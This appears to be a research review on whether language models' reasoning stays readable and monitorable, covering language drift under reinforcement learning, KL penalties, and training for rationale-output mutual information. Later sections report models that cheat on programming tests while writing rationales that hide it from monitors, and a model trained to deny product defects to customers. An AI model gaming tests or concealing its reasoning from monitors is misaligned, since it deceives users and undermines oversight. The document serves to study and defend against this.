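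### Why readable rationales matter

Developers increasingly use language models as agents that work through long tasks with little supervision. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) describe a common safeguard in which a second model reads the agent's actions, its rationales or both, and can block an action before it does harm. Rationales are useful to this monitor because they may reveal a plan to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that the opportunity to monitor rationales may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their training choices affect it. Taylor and colleagues, who test models before release at the UK AI Security Institute, report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

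Extreme drift looks like nonsense. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces some of GPT-5's internal reasoning, uncovered by the evaluation group METR, including the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often write illegible rationales followed by a coherent answer, while Claude models are more legible. Some readers dispute that evaluation. Removing the illegible parts considerably lowered performance, so the models seem to have been using them.

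A reward for the final answer does not prevent language drift. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes reinforcement learning as effectively a search for the rationales most useful for reaching a high-reward answer. If a rationale in plain English and one in private shorthand lead to the right answer equally often, they get the same average reward. The reward therefore doesn't correct accidental changes in wording, and these can accumulate over thousands of updates.

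### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known example of drift is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose rationales switched between English and Chinese. Its developers found that an extra reward for keeping to one language made the rationales more readable but lowered performance.

R1-Zero mixed languages in its rationales despite the KL penalty. This is weak evidence against penalties in general, because the penalty was tiny and DeepSeek kept updating the reference model, so later reference models may already have mixed languages.

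The loss of accuracy from the language reward seems avoidable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment on a small model in which rewarding only accuracy reduced language consistency to zero. Adding a language-consistency term restored it without reducing accuracy.

Sullivan and Koller doubt whether language mixing is drift, since bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence. Mixing can still be a problem for a reader who knows only one of the languages. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a more systematic change, in which a multilingual model's rationales revert to its dominant training language even when the question is in another.

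A KL penalty toward the base model would not fully prevent a model from switching the language of its rationales. Suppose the base model reasons in Greek on about 80% of Greek questions and is right on 20% of those, and reasons in English on the rest and is right on 60% of those. English rationales then make up 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.16), or 43%, of its correct responses. A model that exactly matched the posterior over rationales, given a correct answer, would therefore reason in English more than twice as often as the base model.

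### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller define drift as a KL divergence from human language. Let P be the distribution of rationales and answers that people would write for a question x, and let π be the model's distribution. The drift is

LD(π) = E_x[ KL( P(z,y|x) ‖ π(z,y|x) ) ]

Nobody can compute P, but the proofs only require that it exists and gives every possible text a nonzero probability. This is forward KL with human language as the target.

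They represent training as a series of checkpoints. In reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward for the answer, the expected reward never falls from one checkpoint to the next. In supervised fine-tuning, the model's average fit to a fixed set of questions, rationales and answers never gets worse. They then prove three theorems:

1. Reinforcement learning permits unlimited drift.
2. Supervised fine-tuning permits only a finite amount of drift.
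3. For any cap on drift, a looser cap exists that allows a higher expected reward.

The proof of the first theorem constructs a bad case. For each question, it takes the rationale that people would be least likely to write and follows it with the best answer. It then moves the model's probability toward this response step by step. The reward never falls, but the probability of every other rationale approaches zero, so the drift grows without limit.

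The toy case with rationales A, B and C illustrates this, assuming that people write the three in the same proportions as the base model. If training moves 99% of the model's probability to the odd-looking rationale C followed by the right answer, accuracy is above 99% and the drift in the rationales alone is 4.2 nats. If only a millionth of the original distribution remains, the drift is 13.0 nats.

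The same happens if the model settles on B, the sound method. The drift is 3.1 nats when 1% of the original distribution is left and 10.0 nats when a millionth is left. A model that explained every problem in the same clear way would have very high drift by this definition, although anyone could read its explanations. This is because drift increases when rationales lose variety as well as when they become less readable.

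In supervised fine-tuning, the fixed dataset limits drift. Its distribution D is a constant distance from human language, and the model's distance from D cannot increase on average because its fit to D never gets worse. Together, these two facts bound the model's distance from human language.

However, the bound in the proof can be enormous because it includes the largest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the training data D. If a single text is a million times more common in human language than in D, the bound allows almost a million nats of drift. The theorem therefore shows that the two forms of training differ in kind, but not that supervised models drift less in practice. Sullivan and Koller note that a particular supervised run may drift further than a particular reinforcement-learning run.

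The third theorem relies on the fact that people sometimes give wrong answers. The policy with the highest reward always gives the best answer, so it assigns zero probability to some responses that people write, and its drift is infinite. Mixing a little of this policy into the best model under some cap increases the reward, so the mixture must exceed that cap. The mixture's drift is still finite, and the theorem uses it as the looser cap.

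Sullivan and Koller conclude from this that developers cannot limit drift without limiting reward, and that keeping frontier models' rationales monitorable will therefore harm performance.

### How much reward a cap on drift would cost

The conclusion is stronger than the theorem, which doesn't specify how much reward a cap costs. A short calculation gives the smallest possible cost for a single question. Let p be the accuracy of human-written responses and μ the accuracy of the model. The least drift at which a model can reach μ is

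p · log(p/μ) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − μ))

The model reaches this minimum by raising the probability of every correct response by the same factor and lowering the probability of every wrong response by another. Most training objectives use the KL penalty in the opposite direction, KL(model ‖ base). The table compares the two minimums for a base accuracy of 10%, treating the base model's distribution as human language.

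| Accuracy of the trained model | Least KL(base ‖ model), nats | Least KL(model ‖ base), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 99% | 3.82 | 2.22 |
| 99.99% | 7.96 | 2.30 |
| 100% | infinite | 2.30 |

By Sullivan and Koller's measure, each tenfold reduction in errors adds about 2 nats of divergence from the base model, without limit. A cap of 8 nats would therefore rule out only the last hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy, as long as the model could find the ideal distribution. By the usual training penalty, perfect accuracy requires a finite divergence, equal to the negative logarithm of the base model's accuracy.

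The last row describes the base model conditioned on the right answer. Its drift is infinite by one measure and 2.30 nats by the other. The infinity arises only because the model no longer gives wrong answers. Its rationales have the same distribution as those in the base model's own correct responses, so they are just as readable as those. The third theorem therefore doesn't show that high reward requires unreadable rationales.

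Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They accept that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but argue that this is still drift. If people's reasoning about a very hard problem usually ends in a wrong answer, and a model writes the same reasoning followed by the right answer, then the text no longer means what it did. This is a fair point about models that keep the old rationales. But a model can also write reasoning that people seldom produce but could still follow, such as a new proof.

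The direction of the penalty is less clear in practice than on paper. When GRPO's KL estimator is differentiated directly, its gradient is on average that of KL(reference ‖ model), the direction in Sullivan and Koller's definition. The third theorem then applies, so the optimum stays below perfect accuracy, though the shortfall is small at the usual coefficients. With β = 0.001 and a base accuracy of 10%, the optimum is 99.9%.

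In theory, with any β above zero, the optimal model does not drift from the base model in ways that earn no reward, such as writing in a private dialect that the base model hardly ever uses. But when β is small, the penalty pushes training only weakly toward that optimum. Suppose a rationale contains 100 words that the trained model reliably chooses but the base model would each choose only once in a thousand times. These words add about 690 nats to the KL divergence. At β = 0.001, that is a penalty of 0.69 points, less than the one point for a correct answer. If the model picked up the odd wording together with a method that works, training could preserve both for a long time.

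### Three small models on GSM8K

Sullivan and Koller also tested how much drift occurs in practice. RL's Razor, the finding that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its starting point, suggests there should be little. Sullivan and Koller expect more drift on novel tasks, which a model cannot solve by using its existing behaviour more reliably. A model that has to discover new behaviour may pick up new language with it.

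The experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, none of them instruction-tuned, and the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. These problems are easy for larger current models but hard for models this small, so they stand in for a task that is hard for frontier models. Each model was trained with reinforcement learning and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning on human-written solutions, using five random seeds per method, for a total of 30 runs.

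| GSM8K accuracy in % | Base model, first answer | Base model, last answer | Reinforcement learning | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6 | 2 | 23 | 32 |
| Gemma | 2 | 1 | 12 | 24 |
| Qwen | 41 | 20 | 79 | 63 |

The base models had not learned to stop after answering. They made up another question and answered that too, and only the last answer was scored. Qwen's first answer was right 41% of the time in these cases, so it could gain about two-thirds of its improvement just by stopping, which sharpens an existing ability. Llama and Gemma ended with about three and four times the accuracy of their first and last answers combined, respectively, so they had more to learn.

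To measure legibility, the researchers cut each rationale off at ten points, from the beginning to nine-tenths of the way through. Three small instruction-tuned models read each fragment without seeing the question and guessed the answer the trained model would give. A guess counted as a success if it matched that answer, even if the answer was wrong. The scores below are differences in area under the curve, reinforcement learning minus supervised fine-tuning, so a negative score means the supervised rationales were easier to follow.

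| Difference in legibility | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Checkpoints matched for accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Other seeds as readers, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Other seeds as readers, matched checkpoints | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

The pattern fits the hypothesis, since legibility fell for the two models that had to learn something new, Llama and Gemma, but not for Qwen. Matching the checkpoints for accuracy made little difference. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma drifted less than Llama because it seldom succeeded and so had little to learn from.

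In the lower half of the table, each reader was the same type of model as the writer, trained by the same method but with a different seed. Llama and Gemma runs trained by reinforcement learning were worse at reading one another's rationales than supervised runs were, so the language of each run seems to have drifted differently. A developer therefore can't assume that a second model with the same training could read the first's rationales.

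The drift was mild. In one published example, a trained Llama model is asked how many jewels Siobhan has if she has two fewer than Aaron, who has 25. It writes "2 - 25 = 23" and gives the correct answer, 23. In another, it calls the price of grooming a dog "the cost of the dog". People can still follow both rationales.

The test has some weaknesses. The reader models had at most about a billion parameters, so text that was hard for them might not be hard for a person. The test also favours orderly solutions, like the human ones the supervised models learned from, because they are easy to predict from a fragment. A rationale that leaves its main calculation until the end scores badly even if it is clearly written. Qwen was the only model that mainly sharpened existing behaviour, but it was also the largest, so its size could explain its result instead.

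*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) offers some independent support. It found that reinforcement learning with checked answers can make rationales more useful to a monitor, probably by narrowing the model to more predictable patterns. Training on very hard tasks brought almost none of this benefit.

### Experiments that vary the penalty

The 30 runs don't show whether a KL penalty prevents drift. Sullivan and Koller used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL term, and their list of settings includes clipping limits, learning rates and group sizes but no KL coefficient. The reinforcement-learning runs therefore almost certainly had no penalty. They say they have not tested their third theorem empirically. The natural test would be to repeat the Llama and Gemma runs with several values of the KL coefficient and compare legibility at equal accuracy.

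Researchers who vary the penalty weight β usually report only accuracy. *AGPO* (2026) tried values of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 30.1%, 29.2% and 28.5%, respectively, so the penalty lowered accuracy slightly, but nobody measured how it affected the wording of the rationales.

The closest thing to a test of readability is in *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), which trained the reasoning model QwQ-32B to write fast programs for graphics processors. The model had always begun its rationales with "Okay,", but after about 40 training steps it began some of them with phrases such as "Okay Amigos" and "Okay Holy crap". Repetitive and nonsensical text appeared about 15 steps after these openings became more common.

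Baronio and colleagues added a KL penalty to the loss, with coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01. It slowed learning and did not improve stability. Two other changes, a constant length normalisation in the loss and a tight limit on the size of each gradient step, delayed the onset of nonsensical text until step 100. This was a collapse in training, which also ruins the answers, and its causes may differ from those of drift that makes rationales hard to read but still leads to correct answers. But it is evidence that a KL penalty of the usual size does not reliably keep text sensible, and that stable updates can matter more.

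### Readable rationales that hide the reason for an answer

Even if a penalty keeps rationales readable, they may have nothing to do with the answer. In the TRICE experiments, for example, the guide wrote almost the same reasoning as the unaided model and then added the right answer.

The latent-variable view predicts that whenever the model doesn't need its rationale, the rationale will read like the base model's text but have no influence on the answer. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.9 whether the model writes rationale A, B or C. By Bayes' rule, the posterior over rationales then equals the prior, which is the base model's distribution, so the KL penalty is zero at the optimum.

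UK AISI observed a harmful version of this in a June 2026 study by Golechha, Black and Bloom. The researchers trained models on programming problems they could solve less than 2% of the time. The system prompt described ways to cheat the tests, with a request not to use them. The models learned to cheat anyway because the reward depended on passing the tests.

Golechha, Black and Bloom report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that, without a KL penalty, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model usually described the cheating in its rationale. With a penalty of β = 0.02, it wrote about solving the problem honestly and then cheated, a difference that held across three seeds. A Qwen model of similar size wrote rationales that didn't match its behaviour about 70% of the time without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. They had first noticed the effect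 in an earlier sweep over three values of β.

Their explanation is that the model can cheat without reasoning about it first, so the reward does not depend on what the rationale contains, while the KL penalty favours the earnest problem-solving that the reference model would have written. Two further results support this. The reasoning stayed closer to the reference model, as measured by KL divergence, in the runs with misleading rationales, and applying the penalty only to the program roughly halved the rate of mismatch.

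The three tricks in the experiment were simple and worked on every problem, so the model could easily use them without reasoning first. Cheating that requires planning should be harder to hide, because the model has to write the plan down. But this protection weakens as models become able to do more without writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a rationale, while reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its rationales contain. OpenAI therefore expects models to become harder to monitor through their rationales.

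### Rewarding rationales that predict the output

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) train models to increase the mutual information between rationale and output, which measures how much the rationale reduces uncertainty about the output once the question is known. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* shows that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because a monitor may still fail to understand the text.

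For each question x, the model writes n rationales z with outputs o. The reward for the i-th pair is

r_i = (1/|o_i|) · [ log π(o_i|x,z_i) − log( (1/n) · Σ_k π(o_i|x,z_k) ) ]

where |o_i| is the length of the output in tokens. The second logarithm is the same average over rationales as in JEPO's multi-sample bound, but applied to the model's own output instead of a reference answer. Suppose n is 2 and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own rationale and 0.2 after the other. Before dividing by length, the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after both rationales, as with a model that ignores its reasoning, the reward would be zero.

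Training concentrates on the least informative rationales because the method caps rewards within each group at the 75th percentile. Making the best rationales more informative therefore doesn't increase their reward.

The objective also uses chi-squared divergence to limit how far the model's outputs, given a rationale, can move from a reference model's. It doesn't limit changes to the rationale itself, which LaTRO penalizes. If a rationale must lead to roughly the same outputs as before, the model can't easily give it a new private meaning.

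One experiment started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide the cheating from a monitor. The last two columns show how often a monitor that read only the rationales flagged cheating responses and how often it flagged honest ones.

| Results in % | Cheating | Honest solutions | Cheating flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
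| Reward for longer rationales | 64.4 | 26.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Mutual information with the limit | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |
| Mutual information without the limit | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |

Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all responses to about 17%. Most of the drop came from less cheating, and the rest from better detection. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. Rewarding longer rationales made them about as long but reduced undetected cheating far less, so length was not the main reason for the drop.

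A second test used a GPT-OSS-120B model that had learned from synthetic documents to hide product defects from customers. The share of responses that denied a defect fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the share of those denials that a monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. On three safety benchmarks, with a model that had not been trained to deceive, monitors also became better at predicting from partial rationales whether the response would be safe. One monitor's balanced accuracy on HarmBench rose from 63.8% to 74.6%.

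Mutual information could also rise if the model copied its answer into the rationale. Anwar and colleagues removed the copies they detected and found that the results hardly changed. However, the objective also gives little reward for a rationale that discloses cheating if the model cheats in every response, because the disclosure adds little to what a reader could predict from the question.

The objective also doesn't require readable text. In the toy case, C always leads to the right answer under the reference model, so a model could write C without breaking the limit on outputs. Anwar and colleagues treat legibility as a separate problem, but they measured it in one experiment. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter rationales, which lowered its score for legibility and completeness from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on graduate-level science questions. Their objective then recovered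 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. A reward for longer rationales was competitive in that experiment, so the added length alone may explain much of the recovery.
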